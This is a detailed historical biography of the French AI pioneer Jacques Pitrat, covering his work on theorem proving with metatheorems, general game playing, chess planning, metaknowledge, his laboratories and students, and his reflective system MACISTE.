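# Jacques Pitrat (1934–2019), pioneer of artificial intelligence in France

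## Education and first research, 1954–1967

Jacques Pitrat (1934–2019) was a French computer scientist who began a thesis on artificial intelligence in 1960 and worked in the field until the last months of his life. Colleagues remember him as the pioneer of the subject in France and the supervisor of 70 theses. They also remember his conviction that an intelligent program needs metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge. Cazenave, a former doctoral student, also credits him with the founding paper on general game playing, the design of programs that can play many different games (*Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, 2020).

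Pitrat trained as a military engineer. He entered the École polytechnique, the state engineering school, in 1954 at the age of 20 and joined the armaments engineers in 1957, according to Ganascia (2020) in *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat*. In 1959 he became deputy head of the calculating-machines service at the Laboratoire central de l'armement, the army's central weapons laboratory, where he stayed until 1967. The post put him close to computers when French universities had hardly begun to use them. The first computers had reached France only in the mid-1950s, according to Mounier-Kuhn (2025) in *Pour une histoire de l'intelligence artificielle en France*.

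In January 1951 the CNRS, the national research organisation that Pitrat would later join, held an international congress in Paris on calculating machines and human thought. Mouyssinat (2019), in *Naissance de l'intelligence artificielle*, calls it the first conference in artificial intelligence, though nobody used that phrase in 1951. A second congress, at Unesco in 1959, probably mattered more for Pitrat's generation because, according to Mounier-Kuhn, people in French computing discovered there how much non-numerical work was being done abroad, especially in AI.

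That research was largely American. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had coined the English term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a funding request for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, which about ten people attended in 1956. Its programme included machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Pitrat would spend most of his career on machines that improve themselves. The most striking result so far was the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon that proved theorems from the opening of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Whitehead and Russell derived mathematics from logic. Prade and Haton (2022), in *L'œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, think that the program influenced Pitrat. He later wrote several tributes to Simon.

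To prove a formula, a program searches for a sequence of permitted steps that leads from the axioms to that formula. In *La raison*, a chapter of his book on AI, Paul Braffort (1968) shows how quickly this becomes awkward, even in school algebra. In his example, a machine must turn 2m + 2n into 2(m + n) using a few rewriting rules: 2x may become x + x, x + y may become y + x, and brackets may move. The shortest route takes seven steps. The machine has no basis for choosing between the rules, so it must try them all, record its failures and back out of loops. With other rules, it might go on producing new expressions forever. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that steers such a search towards likely solutions without guaranteeing that it will find one.

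Pitrat's first publication, presented in 1961 at the second congress of the French computing association, surveyed methods by which machines might learn. In a 1962 article on the simulation of intelligence by machine, he wrote that the most promising machines were networks meant to imitate the physiology of the human brain. This view was less surprising in 1962 than it seems in light of his later career, which he devoted entirely to symbolic AI (explicit symbols, rules and reasoning, as opposed to neural networks trained on data). Prade and Haton attribute it to cybernetics, the post-war study of control and communication in animals and machines. Barbara, in *La place de la neurophysiologie dans les débuts de l'intelligence artificielle*, describes the link between early AI and brain physiology as quite natural in several countries, including France. Prade and Haton also see the remark as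 early evidence of Pitrat's lasting interest in human cognition. They may be reading too much into it, since he later drew on psychology and logic, while others worked on network machines, such as the Toulouse group that studied perceptrons, an early kind of neural network.

### The thesis program

In 1965 Pitrat published a paper on a program that chooses the theorems it proves. He presented the full work in his thèse d'État, the higher of the two French research doctorates of the time, which he defended at the Paris Faculty of Sciences on 28 April 1966. The thesis covered theorem-proving programs that use heuristic methods. René de Possel, who ran the digital side of the Institut Blaise-Pascal, chaired the jury. Mounier-Kuhn describes the institute in *The Institut Blaise-Pascal (1946-1969) from Couffignal's Machine to Artificial Intelligence* (1989) as France's first laboratory devoted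 to electronic computers. Pitrat moved to the CNRS in 1967, and in 1970 the publisher Dunod released the thesis as a 120-page monograph, *Un programme de démonstration de théorèmes*.

Pastre (2020), who wrote her own theses on theorem proving under Pitrat, describes the program in *Démonstration Automatique Métathéorèmes Connaissances déclaratives*. The program dealt with propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by words such as "not" and "implies". Pitrat wanted a general program that would accept different sets of axioms for that logic, and discover theorems as well as prove them. A truth table settles mechanically whether any formula of propositional logic is valid, so the hard parts were finding a derivation from the given axioms and picking out the formulas worth having from infinitely many valid ones.

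Pastre works with a set of three axioms due to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. With → for "implies" and ¬ for "not", they are:

- Axiom 1: (p → (q → r)) → ((p → q) → (p → r))
- Axiom 2: p → (q → p)
- Axiom 3: (¬p → ¬q) → (q → p)

The letters stand for any formula, and one rule, detachment, produces new theorems by inferring q from p and p → q. To use the rule, the program has to make two formulas match. Axiom 1 begins with p → (q → r), and axiom 2 reads p → (q → p). The two match when p replaces r, and detachment then yields (p → q) → (p → p). Replacing q by p as well would also make them match, but would yield a weaker theorem, (p → p) → (p → p). The program therefore needs the most general substitution that works, and Pitrat devised an algorithm to find it, which he named derivation.

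The logician John Alan Robinson published an algorithm for the same job in 1965 and called it unification. He used it in resolution, a method of proof that assumes the opposite of the statement to be proved and combines formulas by a single rule until a contradiction appears. Two of Pitrat's former students disagree about how much he owed Robinson. Ganascia writes that Pitrat programmed unification and resolution, which Robinson had just invented. According to Pastre, the two men found their algorithms independently, and Pitrat could not publish his until he had defended his thesis.

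Pastre's account is more reliable than Ganascia's here. She specializes in theorem proving, goes through the thesis formula by formula, and uses Pitrat's own name for the algorithm. The program she describes does not look like resolution, since it works forward from axioms by detachment and does not use refutation. Ganascia may have been thinking of Pitrat's teaching. *Jacques Pitrat Directeur de recherches, directeur d'équipes en IA* (Grandbastien and Baron, 2020) lists both resolution and unification among the topics of his first AI course, in 1967–68. Robinson published first, and the field adopted his term for the algorithm.

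Substitution and detachment are enough in principle, but they make for long proofs. Pitrat's remedy was the metatheorem, a theorem about what can be proved in a theory, as opposed to a theorem within it. Pastre's main example lets the program swap two conditions. Using ⇒ for "if the left side is a theorem, so is the right", it reads:

p → (q → r) ⇒ q → (p → r)

If a formula of the form p → (q → r) is a theorem, one can derive q → (p → r) from it in four steps.

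| Step | Formula obtained | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p → (q → r) | Assumption |
| 1 | (p → q) → (p → r) | Detachment, from axiom 1 and the starting formula |
| 2 | q → ((p → q) → (p → r)) | Axiom 2 allows any condition in front of a theorem, here q |
| 3 | (q → (p → q)) → (q → (p → r)) | Detachment, from axiom 1 and step 2 |
| 4 | q → (p → r) | The left half of step 3 is a case of axiom 2, so detachment removes it |

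Once the program has done this, it does not need to repeat the work. It can swap the conditions of any theorem of the right form in a single step. Axiom 2, p → (q → p), has this form, and swapping its conditions gives q → (p → p). The program can then replace q with any known theorem and detach it, leaving p → p, which means that every proposition implies itself. This result is not among the axioms, so it needs a proof even though it looks obvious. It comes after the swap rule in Pastre's list of the program's results.

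Pitrat's program had to find its metatheorems itself, rather than have a programmer supply them, because it was meant for many sets of axioms. A shortcut such as the swap rule, which rests on axioms 1 and 2, could not be assumed to hold in all of them. Newell, Shaw and Simon, by contrast, had built a similar shortcut into the Logic Theorist, the rule of chaining, which derives p → r from p → q and q → r.

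For this it used rules one level higher, which Pitrat called meta-metatheorems. Eight were general, including one stating that if a leads to b and b leads to c, then a leads to c. Others depended on the axioms in use, such as the rule that any theorem of the form p → q supplies a metatheorem p ⇒ q. Applied to axiom 2, this rule gives p ⇒ (q → p), which allows any condition to be put in front of a theorem, as in step 2 of the table. The axiom-dependent rules came from a still higher level, the last, which had five rules, all of them general.

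The program used heuristics to choose which results to keep, because a system that produces theorems, metatheorems and rules for making metatheorems soon has too many. It scored every new item for interest, whatever its level. The score took into account the item's structure, its number of logical connectives, and the interest of the items from which it came.

The theorems the program proved were modest. Pastre's list includes the two laws of double negation (¬¬p → p and its converse) and contraposition, (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p), all of which a first course in logic covers. Several years earlier, Hao Wang's *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) had reported machine proofs of nearly 400 theorems, covering everything in *Principia Mathematica* that belongs strictly to logic, and in a richer logic than Pitrat's. But Pitrat's program, unlike Wang's, was not given a list of known theorems to prove,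 and it built some of its own rules of inference. Pitrat evidently regarded this as the main result, since he returned to it in a 1970 paper on the heuristic interest of using metatheorems.

The approach still differed from the prevailing one, as much of the field turned to resolution after 1965. In her summary of a January 1972 AI seminar, Pastre lists the merits of resolution as generality, simple programs and a body of theory, and its drawbacks as heavy formalisation, poor performance, and many papers for few programs. Several of Pitrat's students chose the alternative, which was to imitate what a mathematician does.

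### Claims of priority

According to Cazenave and the CNRS tribute, Pitrat liked to say that he had been the first to translate "artificial intelligence" into French. Baron and Grandbastien (2022), in *Introduction (EN)*, attribute the claim to "several documents" without naming them. All of these reports may well go back to Pitrat himself, and nobody cites a text or a date. The titles of his early publications don't settle the question, since the 1962 article uses "simulation of intelligence" and the thesis uses "heuristic methods". A similar phrase, "artificial thought", was in print before he started, as the title of Latil's introduction to cybernetics, *La pensée artificielle* (1955). The translation is also word for word, so several people could have arrived at it independently. The claim is plausible, given how early he began, but unproven.

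Braffort's *L'Intelligence artificielle* came out in 1968, two years before Pitrat's Dunod monograph, which was therefore not the first French book on the subject. Prade and Haton emphasize this because they feel that French AI researchers have neglected Braffort. His book surveyed the whole field, from games to mathematical reasoning and language, for educated readers, whereas Pitrat's monograph describes one program.

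Braffort's book also complicates the broader claim that Pitrat was the first French researcher in AI. In its *Préface*, Jules Guéron recalls a team formed almost ten years earlier, during preparations for the research centre of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which was later based at Ispra in Italy. Braffort led the team, which worked on information processing in general, including human languages. It therefore began at about the time Pitrat started his thesis, or slightly before. Whether this was earlier AI research depends on how much of the team's first work counts as AI, and the team belonged to a European body rather than a French one. Baron and Grandbastien's narrower claim, that Pitrat was the first in France to take up automated theorem proving after the Logic Theorist, is much easier to defend.

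## His teams, laboratories and students in Paris, 1967–2000

In 1967 Pitrat left the army laboratory for the CNRS, where he spent the rest of his career. He was 33 and moved on secondment from the armaments engineers, according to *Bulletin No 107* (2020) of AfIA, the French AI association. At the Institut Blaise-Pascal he set up an AI research team. Grandbastien and Baron list the ten members it had in 1973. Seven of them held junior teaching posts at universities in Orsay, Caen, Le Mans and Strasbourg, and came to Paris to write their theses. Two of them, Anne Adam-Nicolle at Caen and Martial Vivet at Le Mans, later made their careers at those universities.

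The team belonged to GR22, a medium-sized CNRS laboratory whose researchers mostly taught at the University of Paris 6, now part of Sorbonne University. Claude François Picard had founded the laboratory and led its other original team, on the theory of questionnaires. *Jacques Pitrat, souvenirs, GR22 1972-1980* (Chein, 2022) describes life there from October 1972, when Chein arrived to start a third team, on graphs and combinatorial problems. Pitrat usually came in one day a week. When Chein first met him, Pitrat stood by the door in a white shirt and tie, said little, and seemed to want everyone to get back to work.

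After Picard's death the laboratory needed a director. Pitrat told the CNRS that he would hate the job, but he accepted it because he was the only CNRS research director in a CNRS laboratory and felt morally bound to take it.

Sources disagree on how long he stayed in the post. Ganascia gives 1980–1985, but according to an author's note from his publisher, ISTE, he directed the AI laboratory at Paris 6 for eight years. Ganascia's dates fit the other evidence better. Chein remembers Pitrat accepting the post when Chein was about to leave for Montpellier, which he did in 1980. By 1986 the laboratory had become LAFORIA, with Jean-François Perrot as director. That leaves about six years at most. But authors usually supply such notes themselves, so the longer figure may come from Pitrat, who may have counted differently.

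At LAFORIA, Pitrat led the Metaknowledge team. Jean-Louis Laurière, his former student, led a separate team on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a problem. When Laurière left for the private sector in 1988, several of his researchers joined Pitrat. After a reorganisation in 1995, Pitrat led a wider group of three AI teams working on learning and knowledge acquisition. In 1997 LAFORIA merged with two other laboratories to form LIP6, the university's present computer science laboratory.

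Pitrat retired in 2000, when he reached the age limit, but stayed at LIP6 as an emeritus researcher. His emeritus status must have ended between 2012 and 2018. Baron and Grandbastien write that his colleague Bernadette Bouchon-Meunier, who joined GR22 in 1972, worked with him for more than forty years, until that status ended. In November 2018 he introduced himself at a Sorbonne colloquium as a full-time AI researcher "without affiliation". The CNRS tribute calls him emeritus at his death, but his own description is better evidence than a courtesy title in an obituary. The end of 2015, a date sometimes given, fits, but none of the tributes confirms it.

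### Hostility to AI at Paris 6

According to Chein, many computer scientists and mathematicians at Paris 6 in the early 1970s regarded AI as a scientific hoax. Universities refused posts to people who worked on it and blocked their careers. When Chein was choosing a laboratory, someone told him he surely wasn't going to join that one.

Some critics cited Gödel and undecidability to argue that nobody could solve the problems AI researchers had set themselves. But undecidability only means that no program can settle every case of a problem, and heuristic programs are not meant to do that. Other critics accepted the programs but objected to the name. They found MYCIN, an American program that diagnosed infectious diseases, interesting, but could not see why anyone should call it artificial intelligence.

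Well-meaning colleagues suggested to Pitrat that the French initials IA might stand for *informatique avancée*, advanced computing. He answered that AI used computing but was not part of it. He added that AI researchers had invented many techniques now taken for granted in computing, such as time-sharing and the automatic recovery of unused memory.

Chein wrote this some fifty years later, as an admirer who had moved into AI in the 1980s. But in the 1970s he was an outsider with his own doubts, and he regularly heard what the rest of the department thought of GR22, so he is a good witness to its attitude at the time. AfIA also recalls that AI had immense difficulty gaining recognition, above all from mathematicians.

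Pitrat normally ignored all this as a waste of research time. Chein recalls two exceptions, the directorship and Laurière's professorship. Paris 6 had no specialist appointment committees then, so an assembly of all its professors of mathematics and computer science decided who got a chair. The computer scientists had to agree among themselves, or they would probably lose the post. A group of them, which Chein calls a cabal, wanted to keep Laurière out. In many formal and informal meetings, Pitrat explained and defended Laurière's research point by point until he had won over those who were undecided. Chein gives no date, but this was probably soon after Laurière's thèse d'État in 1976.

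The doubts persisted after that victory, and in the early 1980s they were so widespread that the national committee that evaluates CNRS research asked for a report on AI. Chein wrote it, drawing largely on Pitrat's ideas, but it was quickly forgotten. Official recognition came in 1985–86, when a national AI research programme began funding workstations and meetings.

### Teaching and supervision

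Pitrat taught AI at Paris 6 from 1967 to 1998, mainly in the DEA, the postgraduate year that led to a doctorate. In 1967–68 his course covered game programs, general problem solving and theorem proving, and students also had compulsory courses on automata, formal grammars and logic. He proposed two dissertation topics that year, a theorem prover and a program for solving trigonometric equations, and both grew into theses. In 1986–87 he left the course to four former students, but he was teaching again by 1994–95, when Nathalie Guin, a later doctoral student, attended it. One of his favourite exercises was to write a single program that could both analyse and generate word forms. According to Cazenave, Pitrat used it to test whether students could write general programs.

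Doctoral students met with him individually and at a monthly team meeting. He began each meeting by reporting on articles he had found interesting, often from the journals *Artificial Intelligence* and *Cognitive Science*, and the students then presented work in progress. For people who taught in Caen or Strasbourg, this must have been one of the few ways to keep up with American research.

From 1974 the team also held a colloquium of several days almost every year. Until 1990 it usually met at a university outside Paris, hosted by a local team. The titles follow Pitrat's interests quite closely: theorem proving at Caen in 1974, programs that use large amounts of knowledge at Rouen in 1979, declarative knowledge (facts or rules without instructions for their use) at Le Mans in 1982, and metaknowledge at Chambéry in 1983. The last eight colloquia, from 1994 to 2001, took place on Berder, a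 small island off Brittany. Pitrat also used them to explore unfamiliar subjects, including emotions in 1997.

Pitrat insisted that his students program their ideas, as he did. When Chein could not follow an argument, Pitrat showed him the output of a program that he or a student had written. Baron and Grandbastien connect this habit to his view of AI as an experimental science, in which an idea is a hypothesis and running the program tests it. The rule kept discussion concrete. It also favoured ideas that one person could implement in a few years, which may be why so many of the theses describe a single named system.

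Pitrat never put his name on a paper with a doctoral student. Students published alone, and he cited them carefully when he borrowed an idea. This was generous, but it makes his influence hard to measure, because publication lists don't show what he contributed to his students' work. The evidence is mostly the students' own testimony from a tribute day and a memorial volume, which is likely to be favourable given the occasions.

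In his 1990 book on metaknowledge, Pitrat also criticised the "conjunctive" model of conference reviewing, in which a paper must satisfy every criterion, because it discourages original and risky work. He preferred a "disjunctive" model, in which one good reason to accept a paper can be enough.

### The collaboration with EDF

EDF, the French electricity company, became the team's main industrial partner. Dormoy (2022), in *La collaboration d'EDF avec l'équipe Pitrat, des années 1980 à 2000*, describes the collaboration from inside the company. EDF hired him in 1983 to write an AI thesis under Laurière and told him to do something for nuclear power stations. Nobody had asked Laurière, who nearly threw Dormoy out of his office. Dormoy met Pitrat at the monthly meetings and admits he did not understand Pitrat's first talks.

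EDF's research division then employed several dozen engineers and doctoral students on AI. They installed an experimental system at the Bugey nuclear plant to explain alarms to the operators. A single fault can set off a great many alarms, most of them indirect effects of a few, so the system had to work out what was really happening. The engineers wanted to give such a system a description of the plant and have another program turn that description into working code. Pitrat was trying to do something similar for AI in general.

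In 1989 Dormoy started an AI seminar with colleagues at IBM and Renault, partly to get EDF's own AI groups to talk to each other. As many as 250 people attended, and foreign speakers included Rodney Brooks, who was building six-legged robots at MIT. By the mid-1990s companies had lost much of their enthusiasm for AI, but EDF kept funding the seminar, which continued with LAFORIA as its partner. It met about once a month to hear one outside guest, such as a biologist or a specialist in animal behaviour. Guests could present years of work with no time limit, and sessions lasted up to three hours. Pitrat and Dormoy then took the speaker to dinner near the university and continued the discussion.

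The same agreement supported the Berder colloquia. EDF's researchers could attend, and the company received the team's publications and latest results, while Pitrat's team kept control of the programme. Every year at the colloquia, Pitrat reported on his progress, shared his doubts and complained about how hard the work was.

The sums were modest, according to Dormoy, who argues that companies have money for small research questions and very little for large ones. He helped to design the arrangement, so he is not a neutral source. In his account, the clearest practical returns came from Laurière's side. Laurière had built SNARK, an inference engine, which is a program that applies rules to known facts to derive new ones. EDF used it under an agreement with him, and Dormoy wrote an improved version that was sold as Genesia. From Pitrat's side, EDF gained recruits such as Marc Porcheron, who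 joined its research division after his thesis. Another of Pitrat's students, Marc Bardinet, wrote a thesis in 1993 on finding suitable layouts for the French 400-kilovolt grid.

### Seventy theses

Baron and Grandbastien list all 70 theses, from 1970 to 2002. Sixty-three people wrote them, seven of whom completed both a shorter thesis and a thèse d'État with him. Thirty theses date from the 1970s, twenty from the 1980s, seventeen from the 1990s and three from 2000 to 2002.

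In the 1970s many of the programs did school and university exercises, such as calculating limits, constructing geometrical figures or checking identities. Others dealt with French and other languages. Students wrote programs that held a dialogue in Spanish, paraphrased electricity exercises set in Persian and understood mechanics problems in Arabic. One summarised court decisions on liability for road accidents. Expert systems followed in the 1980s for bridge, personnel selection and assessing the risk of lending to a company (Suzanne Pinson's CREDEX). In the 1990s students wrote more game programs, including one that commented on tarot, the French card game. One late thesis was on tracking vehicles at a crossroads with several cameras.

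Pitrat chose this spread of fields deliberately. He considered only general systems intelligent, and he used each new field to test whether an idea worked outside the one where he had found it. But his students usually built a program for one field, and few attempted anything as general as he wanted.

Laurière (1945–2005) was the student who influenced Pitrat most. His first thesis, in 1971, was on timetables. His second, in 1976, presented ALICE, a language and program for combinatorial problems of all kinds. Chein's team used to compete with him by writing a special algorithm for each problem. Its algorithms beat ALICE on some problems, but ALICE solved several others before the team had written any code. Prade and Haton credit Laurière with laying the foundations of constraint solving, the search for values that meet a set of conditions. Pitrat later modelled his own solver on ALICE.

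Dominique Pastre, whose account of Pitrat's theorem prover appears above, continued to work on theorem proving. She wrote a program for set theory in 1976 and then MUSCADET, the subject of her 1984 thèse d'État. MUSCADET combines knowledge of particular mathematical theories with metaknowledge about methods of proof. She later taught at Paris Descartes University.

Marie-Odile Cordier's 1979 thesis was about a robot that took orders in ordinary language, in the form of cooking recipes. Recipes are a good test because they leave out much that any cook knows, so the program needs practical knowledge as well as grammar. Cordier went on to Orsay and then Rennes.

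Martial Vivet (1945–1999) first worked on a program that verified identities by mathematical induction. His 1984 thèse d'État described CAMELIA, which combined mathematical reasoning with calculation. At Le Mans he worked with the Paris group on AI for teaching, a field that several of Pitrat's other students entered.

Jean-Marc Fouet (1949–2000) moved from the computer-aided design of mechanisms to one of Pitrat's central questions, how a system can use knowledge to make better use of knowledge. He built the GOSSEYN machine for this purpose and presented it in his thèse d'État in 1987. He later worked in Lyon, where he supervised theses on metaknowledge. The deaths of Vivet and Fouet affected Pitrat greatly, and he dedicated the proceedings of the 2000 colloquium to them.

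Bruno Bouzy and Tristan Cazenave both worked on Go, a game in which the programs of the 1990s were far weaker than good human players. Bouzy's 1995 thesis modelled how a human player thinks. He wrote the program INDIGO, and Cazenave ran his own program against it at night. Bouzy later taught at Paris Descartes.

Cazenave's program, the subject of his 1996 thesis, learned by examining its own reasoning. After solving a problem in one position, it used the rules of Go, written in logic, to replace the particular stones with variables. This produced a general rule for discarding useless moves, which could not discard a good one because it followed from the rules of the game. Prade and Haton see the program as a forerunner of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading professionals. The two are alike only in improving themselves, since AlphaGo trained neural networks and Cazenave's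 program derived explicit rules.

Cazenave became a professor at Paris-Dauphine, where he developed Nested Monte Carlo Search, and the editor of the *ICGA Journal*, which covers computer games. A Monte Carlo search judges a move by playing out random continuations, and the nested version uses one such search to guide another. He says he got the idea from Pitrat's bootstrapping, in which each version of a system helps build the next.

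Other former students took the subject abroad, among them Christian Lemaître in Mexico and Felisa Verdejo and Francisco Garijo in Spain.

### Honours

In 1994 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the leading American society in the field, elected Pitrat a fellow. It cited his pioneering role in France and his work on metaknowledge, and called him an "outstanding teacher and student leader". The European association ECCAI, now EurAI, also made him a fellow, apparently in 1999, though Cazenave and Ganascia give no year in their tributes. He contributed to a collection of articles by French fellows in AfIA's *Bulletin No 100* (2018).

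The French association made him an honorary member. He had never missed its annual general meeting, so his absence on 9 October 2019, five days before his death, worried his colleagues. Pitrat was the first French member of the editorial board of *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's main journal, founded in 1970. That invitation is probably the best evidence of his standing abroad, since it came from the researchers whose articles he was reporting on at his monthly meetings.

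## His research from game programs to metaknowledge, 1967–2000

Pitrat had designed his 1966 thesis program to accept different sets of axioms. At the CNRS he applied the idea to games and wrote a program that took the rules of a game as data. He presented it in August 1968 at an international computing congress in Edinburgh. Cazenave (2022) reprints the five-page paper and the questions from the audience in *Jacques Pitrat, l’Intelligence Artificielle et les Jeux*.

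### General game playing

Pitrat wrote the rules of each game as two algorithms, one that listed the legal moves in any position and one that showed whether a player had won. He used a small programming language that resembled FORTRAN but had extra statements for games. Each square of the board was empty or held a friendly or enemy piece of some type. A move could shift a piece, capture one, put a new one on the board or change a piece's type, as when a pawn becomes a queen. The language could describe tic-tac-toe, Go-Moku (five in a row), chess, and cylindrical chess, in which the left and right edges of the board join. It could not describe every game, and the board had to be two-dimensional.

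An algorithm of this kind lists moves but not the conditions that make each one possible, so the program had to analyse the algorithm. It recorded the tests that led to each move and discarded those that no longer mattered. In Pitrat's chess example, an enemy bishop threatens a piece two squares away along a diagonal. The program found four conditions for the capture: an enemy piece stands on the first square, it is a bishop, the square in between is empty, and a friendly piece stands on the last square. To prevent the capture, a player must make at least one of these conditions false by taking the bishop, blocking the diagonal or moving the threatened piece, so the program could ignore all other defences.

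The program attacked by the same reasoning. It looked for wins that lacked only one or two conditions, then for moves that would meet those conditions. Each such move was a threat, which the opponent had to answer by removing a condition it depended on. The program tried the threats with the fewest answers first and gave up when the opponent had too many. In chess this amounts to a series of checks. On a CDC 3600 computer, the program took 47 seconds to find a mating attack that the chess master Edward Lasker had once played, although a quicker mate existed.

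David Levy, a chess player in the audience, asked what the program did when there was nothing to attack. Pitrat answered that it tried to increase the number of moves open to it and reduce the opponent's, though he was still writing that part of the program. This heuristic, called mobility, suits any game because it requires only the rules. Paul Braffort asked how the program compared with others, and Pitrat conceded that he did not expect it to beat a program written for a single game. He thought that specialised programs often advanced the theory of their own problem but not the theory of AI.

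Mobility did badly in a small test thirty years later. At the 1999 colloquium on Berder, Cazenave gave several teams a basic program for Phutball, a board game also called philosopher's football, and an afternoon to improve it. Pitrat's team, Kant, added heuristics, including mobility, to the function that scored positions. The winning team, Plato, ignored the scoring function and wrote a direct rule for choosing moves, which worked far better. A single afternoon's test proves little, but it illustrates a weakness of general heuristics, which contain nothing about what matters in a particular game.

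Barney Pell took up general game playing in the 1990s, and in 2005 Michael Genesereth of Stanford launched competitions in it. Competing programs receive the rules in a form of predicate logic that states the conditions of each move explicitly, whereas Pitrat's program had to extract them from a procedure. He may have learned from this difficulty, since by the early 1980s he wanted to give programs all their knowledge in declarative form.

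### Chess by planning

In the 1970s Pitrat turned to chess combinations, forced sequences that often begin with a sacrifice. The obvious way to find them is by brute force, trying every move, every reply and so on. If each side has about 30 legal moves, a search 20 half-moves deep (ten moves by each player) covers about 3.5 × 10²⁹ lines. Alpha-beta, the standard method for skipping lines that cannot affect the result, reduces this at best to about 10¹⁵. Quinqueton (2022), in *Métaconnaissance ou Apprentissage en profondeur ?*, recalls that Pitrat taught these methods in 1974–75 using TECH, an American chess program.

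His own program, which he described in a 47-page article in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1977, instead analysed the starting position carefully, made several plans and tried to carry them out. It analysed later positions only if a plan failed, and then made a new plan to correct the fault. For example, if a plan to give mate on a certain square failed because a knight guarded that square, the new plan might begin by luring the knight away. Because the program considered only moves that served some plan, it could find combinations more than twenty half-moves deep. Prade and Haton compare its strategy to that of a human player and see in it an early form of a system that examines and corrects itself.

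Pitrat also wrote a program that learned combinations by explaining each success and turning the explanation into a general rule. Cazenave later applied the same method to Go. According to Cazenave, Pitrat's work gave rise to explanation-based learning, which needs very few examples and which American researchers developed in the 1980s. Cazenave may be too generous to his former supervisor, but Pitrat published on the idea from 1976, and the Americans Cazenave names published on it from 1984 onwards.

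David Wilkins took a similar approach to planning in PARADISE, the subject of *Using Plans in Chess* (1979). PARADISE used many rules about chess to guide its search, and found combinations up to 19 half-moves deep while examining only tens of positions. Both programs were designed for tactical positions, however, and finding a combination that exists is easier than playing a whole game. Pitrat's program also tended to generate too many plans, so it faced a combinatorial explosion of plans instead of moves.

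Brute-force search prevailed in chess. Belle, the 1980 world computer champion, owed its success to special hardware for fast search. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, a victory that Prade and Haton attribute mainly to computing power. Pitrat responded in *Games: The next challenge* (1998) by asking whether anyone still needed to develop chess programs. He proposed a return to general systems that would receive the specification of a new game and analyse it.

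Cazenave sees AlphaZero as fulfilling this programme. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a single algorithm and surpassed both human players and specialised programs. He also compares its learning, in which each version improves by playing against itself, to Pitrat's bootstrapping. Prade and Haton, also contributors to the memorial volume, however, call AlphaGo's method a quite different approach. Porcheron likewise writes in *Jacques Pitrat, la métaconnaissance et le bootstrap de l’IA* (2022) that such systems rest on different principles.

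The objection is sound, because AlphaZero uses the rules to generate moves and results, whereas Pitrat's program analysed them. AlphaZero also has to train a separate neural network on millions of matches for each new game. Monte Carlo methods had meanwhile transformed computer Go, but Pitrat was unenthusiastic about them and called them "random Go". He was early in asking for one system that could play many games well, but he expected explicit reasoning to produce it.

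### Language and declarative knowledge

Pitrat's interest in language came from the same wish for generality. In 1982 he wrote that the fundamental goal of AI was a general and efficient interpreter of declarative knowledge. If a program could use knowledge in that form, people might eventually give it knowledge in ordinary language, without programming. One of his students, Miguel Tomasena, had just written a system that understood French descriptions of the rules of the card game patience. Pitrat himself worked on understanding written commentaries on chess games.

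He gave the main role to the lexicon, putting much of what the program needed in the entries for individual words. A procedure for analysing sentences can only be used to understand them, but a declarative grammar, which states which sentences are possible, can also be used to produce them. His student François Rousselot built a system that did both. Pitrat brought this research together in *Textes, ordinateurs et compréhension* (1985), which was published in English in 1988.

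### The reply to Dreyfus

Facts and rules without instructions are of little use until something decides when to apply them. Pitrat explained his solution in a reply to Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and critic of AI, whose book appeared in French as *Intelligence artificielle. Mythes et limites*. Pitrat saw two arguments in the book. The first was that computers had limits, and he answered that nobody could show that the human mind was free of the same limits. He agreed completely with the second, that the current approaches to AI would fail.

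Expert systems depended on specialists explaining what they knew, which Pitrat doubted they could do. Much of our knowledge is unconscious, he wrote, and we can recall it when a problem brings it to mind but cannot list it on request. A doctor, for instance, may recognise a disease at once but be unable to write down every rule behind the diagnosis. Programs would therefore have to discover knowledge automatically, which requires knowledge about how to find knowledge.

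The amount of knowledge was a further difficulty, because a program with thousands of pieces of knowledge built into its code would be too large to correct or change. Pitrat wanted to supply the pieces *en vrac*, in no particular order, so that people could easily add, remove or alter any piece. But the program would then need knowledge about how to use knowledge efficiently. He called both kinds metaknowledge.

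Porcheron dates the reply to 1979 and presents it as a forecast of the difficulties expert systems would meet in the next decade. The date is uncertain, because 1979 is the year of Dreyfus's revised American edition and the French translation may have come out later. If it did, Pitrat was commenting on a boom already under way. His argument is good in either case, but it does not answer Dreyfus's more radical claim that much human skill does not consist of rules at all, even unconscious ones. Pitrat assumed that a program could find the missing knowledge and state it explicitly.

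In his lectures, Pitrat took an example of knowledge for finding knowledge from AM and Eurisko, two programs by the American researcher Douglas Lenat. The heuristic is to examine the extreme cases of any concept that involves a set, where the set is very small or very large. Applied to the set of divisors of a whole number, it leads to the primes, which have only two divisors, 1 and themselves, though numbers with very many divisors suggest nothing obvious. The heuristic is not specific to numbers or divisors, so it might lead to discoveries in other areas too.

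### MACISTE

Pitrat began with knowledge for using knowledge, which was easier to write down. An ordinary inference engine contains fixed instructions about which rule to try next and how to check its conditions. In MACISTE, which he started in 1983, Pitrat set out to replace these instructions with rules about using rules. He presented the system at the team's 1985 colloquium, in a paper whose title referred to using a computer without writing programs.

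Quinqueton heard Pitrat explain the approach in Montpellier in 1986. Declarative rules gradually replaced the instructions in the engine. Pitrat joked that one could measure progress by the time needed to halve the number of instructions, like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. When a software engineer asked how he proved that such a program was correct and would stop, he replied with another joke. The question deserved a better answer, since rules in no fixed order can easily trigger each other forever. Pitrat knew the practical risks, and he liked to talk about the "meta-bugs" he had encountered, which were errors in program-writing programs that filled the resulting programs with bugs.

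MACISTE was a reflective system, meaning that it could examine its own knowledge and behaviour and act on what it found. It applied its metaknowledge to that same metaknowledge, for example by compiling it into code that ran fast. It could also observe its own operation to detect errors and wasted effort. Its main purpose was to improve itself, though Pitrat also used it to define metaknowledge for a general problem solver and a theorem prover.

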